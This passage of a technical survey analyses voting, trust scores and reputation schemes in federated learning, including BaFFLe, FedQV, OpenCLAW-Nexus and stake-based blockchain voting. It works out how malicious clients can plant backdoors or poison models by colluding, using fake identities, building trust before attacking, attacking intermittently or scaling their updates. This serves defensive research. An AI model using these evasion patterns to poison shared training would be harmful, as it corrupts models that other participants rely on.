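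With ten voters and a quorum of 5, five malicious voters can force the server to reject a clean model. Six can force it to accept a poisoned one, since only four honest voters remain to reject it. The table shows how often this happens when 20% of the clients are malicious and honest voters never make mistakes.

| Clients | Voters | Quorum | Forced rejection possible | Forced acceptance possible | At least one forced acceptance in 100 rounds |
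|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very many | 10 | 5 | 3.3% | 0.64% | 47% |
| 100 | 10 | 5 | 2.5% | 0.39% | 33% |
| Very many | 20 | 10 | 0.26% | 0.056% | 5.5% |
| 100 | 20 | 10 | 0.065% | 0.008% | 0.8% |

The last column assumes that the attackers try in every round. They risk little by doing so in BaFFLe, which can't identify them, and one success may be enough. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) warns that a single round with a malicious majority can destroy the whole training run, and proposes a form of clipping to limit the damage.

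Mistakes by honest voters make the problem much worse. The next table is for ten voters drawn from the 100 clients in the running example. Each honest voter independently misjudges 10% of models, and malicious voters always vote the wrong way.

| Quorum | Clean models rejected | Poisoned models accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 29% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 11% | 3.0% |
| 6 | 3.0% | 11% |
| 7 | 0.5% | 29% |

A quorum of 5 satisfies the earlier inequality with up to four malicious voters, but it still accepts 3.0% of poisoned models, partly because the inequality uses only average numbers of mistakes. Over 100 attempts, the attackers would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

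The best quorum depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, weight the two error rates by how often each kind of case occurs and how much harm a mistake does in it. For the panel in the table, a quorum of 4 is better than a quorum of 5 if the harm from accepting a poisoned model, multiplied by the share of models that are poisoned, is more than 7.6 times the harm from rejecting a clean model, multiplied by the share that are clean. If one model in ten is poisoned, accepting one would have to do more harm than losing about 68 clean rounds. That seems plausible for a backdoor in a medical model, but less so for a small loss of accuracy that later training repairs.

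### How large a panel?

Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, studied the same sampling problem for clients that train the model. They consider servers that combine the sampled updates with a rule such as Krum. Let $\beta$ be the malicious share of all clients, $\alpha$ the share of a sample at which attackers take control, $T$ the number of rounds and $\delta$ the acceptable chance of losing control in any of them. Their condition for the sample size is then

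$$n \ge \frac{\ln(T/\delta)}{D(\alpha,\beta)}, \qquad D(\alpha,\beta) = \alpha \ln\frac{\alpha}{\beta} + (1-\alpha)\ln\frac{1-\alpha}{1-\beta}$$

$D$ measures how far $\alpha$ is from $\beta$. The formula works because the chance of drawing a sample with a malicious share of at least $\alpha$ is at most $e^{-nD}$, and the chance of this happening at least once in $T$ rounds is at most $T$ times that.

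This part of the result applies directly to voters. With 20% malicious clients, a control threshold of half the panel, and a 1% chance of failure over 100 rounds, the formula gives a panel of 42 voters. This is somewhat cautious, since an exact calculation with a majority quorum gives 31 voters for a very large population and 23 for a population of 100.

Those numbers apply only if honest voters are always right. If they sometimes make mistakes, $\alpha$ should be the share of malicious voters that the panel can tolerate, which is 44% at an error rate of 0.1 and 37.5% at 0.2. The formula then gives 61 and 114 voters, respectively. A consortium of 100 clients can't supply 114, so it may gain more by improving the test that voters run than by adding voters.

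Allouah and colleagues also found, in an experiment on FEMNIST with 150 clients, 30 of them malicious, that training over 500 rounds failed when the server sampled fewer than 30 clients per round. With 15 malicious clients, a slightly stricter version of their formula gave minimum samples of 26 for 500 rounds and 29 for 1,500. Longer training needs only a slightly larger sample because the minimum depends on the logarithm of the number of rounds.

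They also find that beyond a second, larger threshold, sampling more clients no longer reduces the order of magnitude of the error that attackers cause. This limit doesn't apply to votes, because the chance of a malicious majority keeps falling roughly exponentially as the panel grows. But larger panels also download more data. In the running example, 23 BaFFLe voters would download about 23 GB per round in total.

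Blockchain designers choose committee sizes by similar reasoning. Ethereum requires at least 128 members, a size at which the chance of a two-thirds malicious majority is negligible, according to *Wonderboom* (2026). *QScale* (2025) uses a stricter target for networks of 500 and 1,000 participants, calculating the committee sizes that keep the chance of attackers blocking progress by staying silent below one in a billion. A committee has to be nearly as large as the network to make wrong decisions rare enough as well.

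### Who turns up to vote

The formulas assume that honest and malicious clients are equally likely to be available. An attacker can keep its clients online all the time, while honest phones are often off or busy. If all 20 malicious clients are online but only 40 of the 80 honest ones are, a third of the available clients are malicious. A panel of ten then has enough malicious voters to force an acceptance 5.9% of the time instead of 0.39%, and enough to force a rejection 19% of the time.

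Low turnout is risky even if attackers don't plan for it. *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (Maric and Abbas, 2026) describes simulations with 200 clients, 15% of them malicious, and a defence that tolerates up to a third. When only about four clients took part per round, the malicious share reached that limit in more than 21% of rounds. Skipping rounds with fewer than eight clients prevented the resulting errors but slowed training. Collecting updates over several rounds until there were enough of them avoided most of the delay. A server that runs votes among clients could similarly wait for a minimum number of replies before deciding, instead of counting silence as acceptance.

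Drawing several panels per round also gives attackers more chances. If the 20 malicious clients each send a poisoned update, and the server draws a separate panel of ten from all 100 clients for each update, the chance that at least one panel has six or more malicious voters is about 8% per round. *NOMAI* (2026) gives a formula for the chance that every one of several non-overlapping committees stays within its limit, which is the right quantity to calculate in such a scheme.

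### When more voters are better

Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, gives the classic argument for pooling judgements. If voters decide independently and each is right with the same probability above one half, a majority is more likely to be right the more voters there are, and the probability approaches certainty. For example, if three voters each make a mistake 15% of the time, the majority is wrong when two or all three of them do, which has a probability of

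$$3 \times 0.15^2 \times 0.85 + 0.15^3 = 6.1\%$$

With 11 such voters, it is only 0.27%.

The theorem also implies that a majority is less likely to be right when the vote is close. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the example of 14 independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time. Their majority is right 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time when the vote is 8 to 6. A server could respond to a close vote by drawing a second panel. In *DICE* (2026), a scheme for adapting pretrained models, a new random committee votes on disputed results. The scheme limits the number of committees for each dispute, because attackers could otherwise keep demanding new ones.

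Votes cast in secret are not necessarily independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that people who never speak to each other can still make the same mistake because they saw the same misleading evidence. BaFFLe's voters all apply the same statistical test to the same models. On FEMNIST, they missed every attack when their shared history was too short, and adding more voters would probably not have helped.

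Suppose the three voters share a single judgement with a probability of 0.3 and otherwise decide independently. The majority is then wrong with a probability of

$$0.3 \times 15\% + 0.7 \times 6.1\% = 8.8\%$$

A panel of 11 voters is still wrong 4.7% of the time, and no panel can get below 4.5%, because the shared judgement is wrong that often. This setup is close to the "opinion leader" model in jury theory, in which voters copy one person's judgement with some probability. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) translates that model into ordinary correlation coefficients. Here, the correlation between any two voters is 0.3.

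Panels with the same correlations between pairs of voters can perform very differently, depending on the pattern of dependence, as *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) notes in its summary of earlier work. For example, suppose 37% of models are hard to judge, and each voter independently gets 40.5% of the hard ones wrong and none of the others. As before, each voter is wrong 15% of the time and the correlation between two voters is 0.3. A panel of three now does worse than before, with an error rate of 13%, but a panel of several hundred is almost always right, because most voters judge even the hard models correctly.

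If most honest voters misjudge a certain kind of attack, adding voters makes the wrong verdict more likely. This could happen when a backdoor affects only a class that few clients have examples of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more realistic version of the jury theorem in which the facts of some cases mislead most voters. Larger groups still do better overall, but even an infinitely large group gets those cases wrong.

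Li and Hai derived a formula for the error of an unlimited panel with correlated voters. With $p$ for each voter's accuracy, $\rho$ for the correlation between the scores behind their votes and $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution, it is

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

They also measured correlations among 28 language models that voted on tasks such as fact checking and code review. Openly available models from different families had an average correlation of about 0.6. At that level, a panel of unlimited size whose voters are each wrong 15% of the time would still be wrong about 9% of the time.

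Federated clients may do better than this, since each one tests the model on different data. An operator can check by having clients vote on models known to be clean or poisoned and counting how often they make the same mistakes. In Li and Hai's tests, setting the quorum according to the harm done by each type of mistake reduced the average loss by 13% compared with a simple majority. Also accounting for correlations increased the reduction to 16%. Roughly estimating the harm is therefore a sensible first step, even without good estimates of the correlations.

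### Guessing the number of attackers

All these calculations need an estimate of how many clients are malicious, because nobody running a real system knows the true number. A common approach is to multiply the assumed malicious share by the number of clients in the round, as *SWB-DM* (2026) does when it sets up Krum for comparison. In the running example, this gives two attackers among ten clients. But even if the assumed share is right, this estimate is too low in about 32% of rounds, because the random draw includes three or more attackers.

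Such an underestimate can be very costly. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, prove that a defence designed for fewer attackers than are present can fail completely. If it is designed for too many, the loss is limited. With $n$ clients, $f$ attackers and an assumed number $\hat{f} \ge f$, the best guarantee that any such rule can offer leaves an error proportional to

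$$\frac{\hat{f}}{n - f - \hat{f}}$$

The error also grows with the differences between honest clients' data. With 16 clients and 4 attackers, the fraction is 0.5 if the server assumes 4 attackers and 1.4 if it assumes 7.

They tested this on CIFAR-10 with a trimmed mean, which drops the $\hat{f}$ highest and $\hat{f}$ lowest values of each parameter and averages the rest. The attackers sent random numbers. The table shows the model's accuracy.

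| Attackers assumed | Very uneven data, no attackers | Very uneven data, 4 attackers | Nearly even data, no attackers | Nearly even data, 4 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6% | 10.0% | 80.2% | 10.0% |
| 3 | 51.9% | 11.5% | 78.3% | 25.7% |
| 4 | 48.5% | 54.6% | 77.9% | 75.8% |
| 7 | 43.4% | 43.7% | 77.9% | 74.0% |

When there were four attackers, assuming three left the model close to guessing on very uneven data. Assuming seven lowered accuracy by 11 percentage points on that data and by only about 2 on nearly even data. Overestimating is safer, but if the data were very uneven and there were no attackers, assuming seven would lower accuracy by 22 points.

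Underestimating the number of malicious clients is also dangerous when clients vote. If an operator expects at most two malicious voters out of ten and sets the quorum for rejecting a model at three, three malicious voters can together block every clean model.

Overestimating the number of malicious clients does less harm in a vote to accept or reject a model. With an honest error rate of 0.1, a quorum of 5 out of ten satisfies the inequality for any number of malicious voters from zero to four, so a quorum chosen for four also works when there are none. However, a higher estimate requires a larger panel. If the operator assumes that 30% of clients are malicious instead of 20%, the sampling formula gives 106 voters instead of 42. In schemes that use votes to select updates, such as Snowball, overestimating also wastes honest clients' work, as it does in the trimmed mean.

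A server that counts votes between updates can avoid some of this uncertainty by including clients it didn't sample. In *Delayed Momentum Aggregation*, Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada (2025) have the server store each client's latest contribution and combine the stored ones with the new ones. In their tests, 20% of clients were malicious and 10% of clients took part in each round. Combining the contributions keeps the malicious share at 20% in every round, even if most of the newly sampled clients are malicious. The method gave the best accuracy, including in cases where existing methods failed. Stored updates become outdated as the model changes, so the method works best when the model changes slowly and clients take part fairly often. BaFFLe can't reuse votes this way, because a client's verdict on an earlier model doesn't show whether the new one is poisoned.

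## Turning votes into trust scores and weights

A quorum determines whether the server accepts one contribution. The server can also use the votes to decide how much weight to give a client's updates, in the current round or in later ones.

### Exclude, weight or keep a record

Suppose a panel of ten votes on updates from three clients. Client A gets nine approvals, B gets six and C gets two. The server can do one of three things with these votes:

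- It can exclude every update with fewer than five approvals. A and B then count fully and C doesn't count at all.
- It can weight the updates by their approvals, at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. C then supplies 12% of the average.
- It can add the votes to a record from earlier rounds and weight each client by its record. If C's record was perfect and the latest vote counts for 5% of it, C's trust score only falls from 1 to 0.96.

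Excluding an update stops any poison in it completely, but wastes an honest update if the panel misjudges it. Weighting reduces the effect of a wrong judgement but lets some of the poison through. *Federated Art Chase* (2026) describes a test of FLTrust with ten clients, in which honest clients had average trust scores of 0.38 to 0.43 and malicious ones 0.16 to 0.29. No client's score reached zero. Most of the malicious clients' data was clean (80% in the backdoor test), so their updates still pointed partly in the right direction, and the backdoor's success rate fell only modestly.

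The evidence favours weighting for accuracy. Younesi, Kiss and colleagues (2025) combine it with exclusion in a scheme called *FLARE*, which is unrelated to the scheme of the same name that compares internal outputs. Clients with trust above a threshold count fully, those between half the threshold and the threshold count partly, and those below half are excluded. Removing the partial weights lowered accuracy by 8.4 percentage points on average, more than removing any other component did. The small advantage that Shrestha and Joshi found for weights without screening should also come from the methods themselves, since they kept the data, attackers and order of participation the same for every method.

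A record is most useful when a single vote gives little information about a client. In *Fast, Private, and Protected*, for example, clients vote only on averaged models. Every client starts with a reputation of 1. After a bad round, the server multiplies the reputation of everyone who trained in it by a penalty below 1, and after a good round it raises their reputations slightly, up to 1. Honest clients therefore also lose reputation when they train in a bad round. If ten of the 100 clients in the running example train in each round and all attackers attack whenever they are drawn, an honest client has an attacker in its group about 88% of the time, so at first its reputation would fall almost as fast as an attacker's.

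### Why weights need a norm limit

A weight of 0.2 reduces an update to a fifth of its size, and an attacker can undo this by multiplying the update by five. Suppose the 80 honest clients in the running example each have a trust score of 0.85 and the 20 malicious ones each have 0.10. The attackers then have 2/70, or 2.9%, of the total weight, instead of the 20% they would have if all clients were weighted equally. They can still replace the model, but they have to multiply their updates by 35 instead of five.

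With both the trust scores and a norm limit of $\tau$, the attackers can shift the average by at most $0.029\tau$ per round. The norm limit alone would allow $0.2\tau$, about seven times as much.

Experiments confirm that weights alone don't stop multiplied updates, as when FLTrust used its trust scores without rescaling. Younesi and colleagues clip every update to the median length before weighting it. When 20% of clients were malicious and multiplied their updates by a factor of two to ten, the scheme reached 89.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with clipping and 81.5% without it.

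Trust scores should also not go below zero. When Cao and colleagues gave negative weights to updates that opposed the reference, the error rate on digits was 28% without an attack and at least 90% under every attack they tried.

### How OpenCLAW-Nexus builds a record

*OpenCLAW-Nexus* (Jia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses a record of votes for nearly everything. It has no central server, so the clients combine the updates and keep the scores themselves. After each round, at least three clients act as voters and test whether adding a given client's update improves the model's accuracy. Each voter uses a different part of a public set of labelled examples, and a public rule assigns the parts so that voters can't pick convenient ones.

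The outcome $o$ is 1 if most of the voters find an improvement and 0 otherwise. It updates two counts for client $k$, one of successes and one of failures:

$$\alpha_k \leftarrow \lambda\,\alpha_k + o, \qquad \beta_k \leftarrow \lambda\,\beta_k + (1 - o), \qquad r_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{\alpha_k + \beta_k}$$

The trust score $r_k$ is the share of successes, and the discount $\lambda = 0.95$ gives older outcomes less weight. The success and failure counts both start at 1, so a new client has a trust score of 0.5. One success raises it to 1.95/2.90, or 0.67, and one failure lowers it to 0.33. Later outcomes have less effect because the sum of the two counts grows towards 20. Once a client has a long record, a single outcome changes its trust score by at most 0.05.

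When the system picks which clients will train, trust counts for 30% of the decision, and hardware, workload and connection speed count for the rest. The system also multiplies each client's trust score by its number of examples to get the client's weight in the average. Finally, clients vote on whether to accept the new model, which needs 67% of the trust-weighted vote.

Nothing limits the length of an update, so the weights in the average have the weakness described above. Clients clip their gradients during training to protect privacy, but a malicious client can skip that step on its own device. A client with a trust score of 0.2 could also regain its full influence by claiming to have five times as many examples.

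### Do three voters judge better than one?

The three voters can make the same mistake, so Jia and colleagues give a bound on the error rate of their majority. With $\eta$ for one voter's error rate, $\rho$ for the correlation between voters' errors and $m$ for the number of voters, it is

$$\eta + \rho\,\eta(1-\eta)\,\frac{m-1}{m}$$

With an assumed error rate of 0.15 per voter and a correlation of 0.22, estimated from how often voters agreed, the bound for three voters is 0.169. That is higher than the 0.15 for a single voter, so the bound doesn't show that voting helps. No other values would show it either, because the bound's second term is never negative.

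Voting probably helps. In the earlier model in which voters sometimes share a single judgement, a panel of three has an error rate of about 8% when the correlation is 0.22. Testing one voter against three would settle the question, but Jia and colleagues don't report such a test.

### The 1,000-node test

Jia and colleagues ran the system on 1,000 machines from three cloud providers in nine regions. Only the 200 machines with graphics processors trained the model, 100 of them in each round, and the other 800 helped vote and relay messages. The task was CIFAR-10 with uneven data, and 5,000 of its images served as the public examples.

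Without attackers, the model reached 77.3% accuracy. When 20% of the clients reversed their updates, it reached 72.6%, compared with 73.1% for FLTrust and 71.4% for BALANCE, a scheme without a server, in which clients check updates for similarity to their own. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the lead over BALANCE is modest. Most of these figures come from single runs, so they don't show reliably which of the three is best.

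The system reached 67.3% accuracy against colluding attackers who stay close to the average honest update, compared with 58.4% for Krum. The record may help here because a small harmful effect becomes clearer over many rounds.

They also tested backdoors, but report only accuracy on clean images, which doesn't show whether the defence worked.

Choosing trainers by trust had a larger effect than the weights did. In this test, 20% of the candidates were unreliable and sent wrong updates 40% of the time. A round counted as successful if it finished in time, won the vote and didn't lower accuracy on the public examples. With random selection, 71.8% of rounds succeeded. Selecting for hardware alone raised this to about 83%, and adding trust raised it to 91.9%.

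The scores took about 50 of the 100 training rounds to separate honest clients from unreliable ones. Until then, the system performed about as well as plain averaging, so the scores offered little protection. By the end, honest clients had scores above 0.85 and unreliable ones below 0.40. Under the formula, a client that fails 40% of the time should end up at about 0.6, so something else must have lowered the unreliable clients' scores.

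The system depends on a public set of examples that everyone trusts. Unlike FLTrust, it doesn't need a server with private data, but its public set had 5,000 examples, compared with FLTrust's default of 100. Attackers also know what is in the set, so they could train their updates to do well on the public images and earn trust, a risk that Jia and colleagues acknowledge.

### Newcomers' votes

In another test, an attacker added up to 300 Sybil identities (accounts all run by the attacker) to 1,000 honest nodes. With 300 of them, the system made the correct decision on 84.2% of proposed models, judged by accuracy on the public examples. The figure was 62.8% when every new identity instead had to solve a five-second computing puzzle before voting, and 47.6% when votes depended on a fixed initial stake.

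Trust weighting can reduce newcomers' share of the vote. If the 300 newcomers each have a trust score of 0.5 and the 1,000 honest nodes each have 0.85, the newcomers hold 150 of 1,000 units of voting weight, or 15%, compared with 23% if every node had one vote.

The reduction looks small, but it can decide a vote. Suppose all the newcomers vote to reject a good model and 15% of the honest nodes do so by mistake. With one vote each, the model gets 65% approval and misses the 67% threshold. With trust weighting, it gets 72% and passes. The advantage disappears if the new identities first behave well enough to reach 0.85 themselves. (The system also makes newcomers wait 100 rounds before they can take part in the votes with the highest thresholds, such as those on changing its rules.)

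### Building trust before attacking

*Hybrid Reputation Aggregation* (2025) warns that an attacker may behave well to gain trust and attack later. In OpenCLAW-Nexus, a client with a long, perfect record has a success count of 20 and a failure count of almost zero. If it then attacks in every round and the voters catch it every time, its trust after $k$ attacks is $0.95^k$.

| Attacks in a row | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 13 | 14 |
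|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust score | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.49 |

The client can therefore attack for 14 rounds before its trust falls below a newcomer's. Its trust averages 0.73 during those attacks, and a single attack may be enough to plant a backdoor.

The attacker doesn't need a long record. Ten good rounds raise a newcomer's trust to 0.94, and it then takes seven bad rounds to bring the score below 0.5. The attacker can therefore make seven attacks after ten useful updates.

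A stronger discount would make the system react faster. At $\lambda = 0.8$, trust would fall below 0.5 after four attacks instead of 14. But a single wrong vote against an honest client with a perfect record would lower its trust by 0.2 instead of 0.05. Jia and colleagues leave for future work the analysis of attackers who first build up trust.

A server could instead use a client's record to lower its influence, but never to raise it above that of an ordinary client. It would still need to judge each new update on its own, since a client's past behaviour doesn't show whether its latest update is poisoned.

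### Attacking now and then

An attacker can also mix good and bad rounds indefinitely. Suppose a client attacks in every tenth round, and the voters judge every update correctly. Under the 0.95 discount, its trust score eventually averages 0.9, falling to about 0.88 after each attack and recovering to 0.92 before the next. Every attack therefore enters the aggregate with nearly full weight.

Voters' mistakes make such a client even harder to spot. If the outcome of the vote is wrong 15% of the time, an honest client's score averages 0.85 and the intermittent attacker's averages 0.78. An honest client's score typically varies by about 0.06 around its average just by chance, so at any moment many honest clients will look no better than the attacker.

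Researchers have long known this as an on-off attack. *A Trust-based Pollution Attack Prevention Scheme in Peer-to-Peer Streaming Networks* (2014) describes it in video streaming, where a participant alternates between sending clean and corrupted pieces of video. The attack works because trust systems have to tolerate some accidental errors. The proposed remedy is to make trust fall faster than it rises.

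A participant can regain lost trust quickly unless a rule slows the recovery. In a simulation in *Achieving Trust-Based and Privacy-Preserving Customer Selection in Ubiquitous Computing* (2019), a participant reached a trust score of 0.82 after five honest tasks. It then lost trust by giving false feedback, but needed only four more tasks to get back to 0.80. Adding a rule that detected the sudden change slowed this recovery.

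Younesi and colleagues apply the same remedy to federated learning. Their trust score rises by 0.05 after a good round and falls by 0.15 after a bad one. They tested it against clients that behaved honestly 70% of the time, and reached 87.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The expected change in such a client's trust per round is

$$0.7 \times 0.05 - 0.3 \times 0.15 = -0.01$$

so the client slowly loses trust. The break-even point is one attack in four rounds. A client that attacks in every fifth round would lose 0.15 and regain it over the next three rounds, so its trust would never fall below 0.85 once it had reached 1. The test therefore used attackers who misbehaved slightly too often to keep their trust, and an attacker that knew the rule would simply attack less.

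### FedQV: a budget that runs out

A voting budget limits the total influence that a client can use during training, whereas a track record lets a well-behaved client keep its influence indefinitely. *FEDQV* (Chu and Laoutaris, 2024) takes this idea of a budget from quadratic voting, in which each voter has a budget of credits and spends $v^2$ credits to cast $v$ votes.

Under this pricing, a client gets fewer votes in total if it concentrates its credits in one round. A client with 30 credits can buy about 5.5 votes in a single round. If it instead spends three credits in each of ten rounds, it gets about 1.7 votes per round, or 17 in total.

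Quadratic voting also reduces the advantage of clients with a lot of data. In an example by Chu and Laoutaris, two honest clients have one unit of data each and a malicious one has, or claims to have, two. Plain averaging gives the malicious client half of the weight. With square roots, the weights are 1, 1 and 1.41, so the malicious client's share falls to 41%. The gain is small, and an attacker can undo it by splitting its data between two accounts, which get one vote each.

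FedQV also uses a similarity test. Each client reports the cosine between its trained model and the previous shared one, and the server rescales the reports so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. It excludes clients whose rescaled score $\bar{s}$ is at most 0.2 or at least 0.8, and reduces their budgets. With $D$ for the amount of data and $B$ for the remaining budget, each other client gets

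$$v = \sqrt{\min\bigl(D\,(1 - \ln \bar{s}),\; B\bigr)}$$

votes, which are its weight in the average. The server then subtracts $v^2$ from the budget. (The tests used a budget of 30. A client with hundreds of examples would spend that in one round if $D$ were the raw count, so Chu and Laoutaris presumably used smaller units.)

If the rescaling covers the clients in one round, one of them always gets 0 and another gets 1, so the server excludes at least two clients per round even if everyone is honest. With ten clients per round, as in the tests, that is at least a fifth of the updates.

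FedQV can work with secure aggregation because clients calculate their own similarity scores. But a client can lie about its score, and under secure aggregation the server can't check it. Chu and Laoutaris prove that a client doesn't benefit from lying, because it risks losing its budget. Their proof compares a client's gain from voting with the cost of its votes, but an attacker who wants to damage the model may accept that cost.

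The table shows accuracy with 30% of 100 clients malicious.

| Attack | Digits, plain average | Digits, FedQV | CIFAR-10, plain average | CIFAR-10, FedQV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designed against Krum | 10.6% | 98.0% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| Min-Max (stays within the spread of honest updates) | 35.0% | 85.3% | 10.0% | 19.1% |
| Random noise | 9.7% | 10.5% | 15.3% | 19.8% |
| Multiplied backdoor | 10.3% | 11.2% | 10.0% | 28.6% |
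| Designed against FedQV | 71.4% | 56.9% | 10.0% | 11.1% |

FedQV does very well against the attack in the first row, but multiplied updates still defeat it because it limits the weight of an update but not its length. The backdoor in the fourth row worked on 99% of its inputs on digits and 68% on CIFAR-10. In the last row, the attackers adjust both their model and their similarity score. FedQV did worse than plain averaging on digits there, although the results varied widely between runs.

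Chu and Laoutaris also tried giving clients with good reputations larger budgets and denying votes to those with poor ones. When half the clients were malicious, this improved accuracy under the noise and multiplication attacks by at least 26%. They present FedQV as an addition to other defences, which seems the right way to use it. When 10% of clients ran the attack designed against FedQV, adding FedQV to Multi-Krum raised accuracy from 53.0% to 73.4%.

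### How detection errors become trust errors

A trust score can only be as good as the judgements behind it. Bouchiha and Blanc (2026), in *Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning*, measured how often seven defences caught malicious clients and how often they wrongly flagged honest ones. They then simulated trust scores using these rates. In each round, a client passed or failed at random, with a probability set by the measured rates. Its score combined this result with a measure of how far its update was from the others.

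The table shows five of the defences on Fashion-MNIST with uneven data and 20 clients, six of which carry out a backdoor attack. AutoDFL ranks updates by how much they improve accuracy and loss, and DeepSight clusters them by several features. R2-NNM, Bouchiha and Blanc's own method, blends each update with its nearest neighbours before applying Multi-Krum.

| Defence | Attackers caught | Honest clients flagged | Average trust, honest | Average trust, malicious |
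|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 96% | 26% | 0.80 | 0.09 |
| FLAME | 96% | 41% | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| AutoDFL | 49% | 29% | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| DeepSight | 0% | 0% | 0.97 | 0.76 |
| R2-NNM | 96% | 26% | 0.82 | 0.10 |

Missed attacks raise the trust of malicious clients, as with AutoDFL, and false alarms lower the trust of honest ones, as with FLAME. The size of the trust gap between the two groups is less certain. DeepSight flagged no clients, yet the trust of malicious clients still ended up 0.21 below that of honest ones. That difference must come from the distance measure, which probably also contributes to the gaps for the other defences.

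AutoDFL's result suggests a weakness in OpenCLAW-Nexus, whose voters also judge updates by accuracy. In a test on traffic signs, AutoDFL caught only 18% of the attackers. It kept 13 of the 20 updates in each round, so rejecting seven at random would have caught 35%. Backdoored updates evidently looked better than honest ones. Voters who check only accuracy could make the same mistake in every round, and the attackers would then earn high trust from their record.

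Honest clients also lose trust when attackers wait before attacking. Multi-Krum wrongly flagged 7% of honest updates when the attack began in round 0 and 26% when it began in round 60. Bouchiha and Blanc suggest that late attackers have more time to blend in. A simpler explanation is that Multi-Krum keeps a fixed number of updates, so while the attackers behave well and gain trust, it has to reject more honest updates.

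With false alarms at this rate, rules that lower trust quickly would penalise honest clients. Under the rule by Younesi and colleagues, an honest client loses trust over time if the server flags it in more than a quarter of rounds. Multi-Krum's false-alarm rate of 26% is just above that limit. At FLAME's 41%, an honest client's trust would fall from 0.5 to zero in about 15 rounds.

The simulation gives every honest client the same chance of a false alarm in each round. In real training, the honest clients with the most unusual data would probably be flagged repeatedly. At an average false-alarm rate of 26%, most honest clients could then keep nearly full trust while a few lose almost all of theirs.

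## False votes, fake identities and collusion

When clients vote, an attacker can misuse the votes as well as send poisoned updates. The clients it controls can approve each other's poisoned updates, or reject honest ones so that the attacker's updates make up more of the average. They can also copy other voters' verdicts to build up trust without testing anything. An attacker that needs more votes can bribe honest clients or register new accounts. Few of the tests described so far, apart from CrowdGuard's, included voters who lied.

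### Fines for the losing side

In *Defending Against Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning with Blockchain*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023) fine voters who disagree with the majority. They run the vote on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers keep and no single one can alter. Each client starts with 64 tokens, which could stand for real money, and has to stake some of them whenever it trains or votes.

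In each round, a few clients train and the others test the averaged model on their own data. A voter accepts the model if its score is at least 95% of the previous model's. The majority decides, and a tie counts as a rejection. Voters on the losing side forfeit their stakes to the winning side. If the voters reject the model, the clients that trained it also lose their stakes, which go to those who train the next accepted model. A client that can no longer pay has to leave.

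In a panel of ten, each voter stakes 8 tokens. If two attackers approve a poisoned model and the eight honest voters reject it, each attacker loses 8 tokens and each honest voter gains 2.

Dong and colleagues use these payments to argue that a rational attacker should never cast a false vote. Let $r$ be the malicious share of the panel and $\gamma$ the stake. An attacker loses $\gamma$ if $r$ is below one half and gains $\gamma(1-r)/r$ if it is above. The proof averages over every share from 0 to 1:

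$$\int_0^{0.5} -\gamma \, dr + \int_{0.5}^{1} \frac{1-r}{r}\,\gamma \, dr = (\ln 2 - 1)\,\gamma \approx -0.31\,\gamma$$

The attackers' average gain is negative, but they can avoid the losses by colluding. They then know how many of them are on the panel, so they can vote honestly when they are outnumbered and lie only when they will win. The second integral covers only the panels they win, where each gains about $0.39\gamma$ on average. With six of the ten seats, they can pass a poisoned model, take 8 tokens from each of the four honest voters and gain 5.3 tokens each. Five seats are enough to reject a clean model, because of the rule on ties. In the running example, the random draw gives the attackers at least five seats on about one in 40 panels.

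The argument is also limited to gains and losses in tokens. An attacker with 20 accounts can lose at most the 1,280 tokens it started with, plus any it has won since. One of the test models predicts which loans will default, and a fraudulent borrower might gain far more than those tokens are worth from a model that approves bad loans.

Honest clients also lose tokens when another client attacks. If one of ten training clients sends a poisoned update and the voters catch it, the attacker loses 8 tokens and the nine honest clients lose 72 in total. Dong and colleagues found that when many clients were malicious, high stakes shortened the time honest clients stayed in the system.

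In the tests, five of the 50 clients trained in each round and the other 45 voted. At most 20 clients were malicious, so attackers could never win a vote. When malicious clients voted dishonestly on honest updates, they ran out of tokens within about 40 rounds. In the accuracy tests, the malicious clients poisoned their updates but voted honestly, because the theorem had supposedly ruled out false votes. With 40% of clients malicious, the scheme reached 95.5% accuracy on loans, compared with 70.9% for plain averaging. These figures show that honest voters can catch this kind of poisoning, but not what happens when voters lie. (The company FLock.io partly funded the study and employs one of its authors.)

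Even honest voters would accept a slow decline in accuracy. If each model is 95% as accurate as the one before, accuracy falls from 90% to 54% over ten rounds.

### Paying voters to agree

Fining clients that lose the vote encourages them to agree with the majority rather than to vote accurately. If only one client has the data to notice a backdoor, it loses its stake by reporting it, because the others outvote it. A client that expects the others to approve a model does best to approve it too, and has no need to test it first.

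Mugunthan, Rahman and Kagal (2020), in *BlockFLow*, prevent direct copying. Every client scores every other client's model from 0 to 1 and submits the scores in encrypted form. The clients reveal them only after the deadline, so nobody can copy a score unless another client leaks it. (A lazy client could still repeat the previous round's median scores, which would often be close.)

Each client then gets a grade for its model, based on the median of the scores it received, and a grade for its judgement. If the client's score for some model differs from the median by $t$, its judgement on that model earns

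$$\max\left(0,\; \frac{0.5 - t}{0.5 + t}\right)$$

A client's voting grade depends on its worst vote. If that vote differs by 0.1 from the score most clients gave, the client gets a grade of 0.67, and if it differs by 0.5, the grade is 0. The system rescales both of the client's grades so that the best client gets 1, then uses the lower one to set the client's weight in the average and its share of a refunded deposit. If most clients give a backdoored model 0.8 and one client with unusual data correctly gives it 0.3, that client loses all its weight and its refund for the round.

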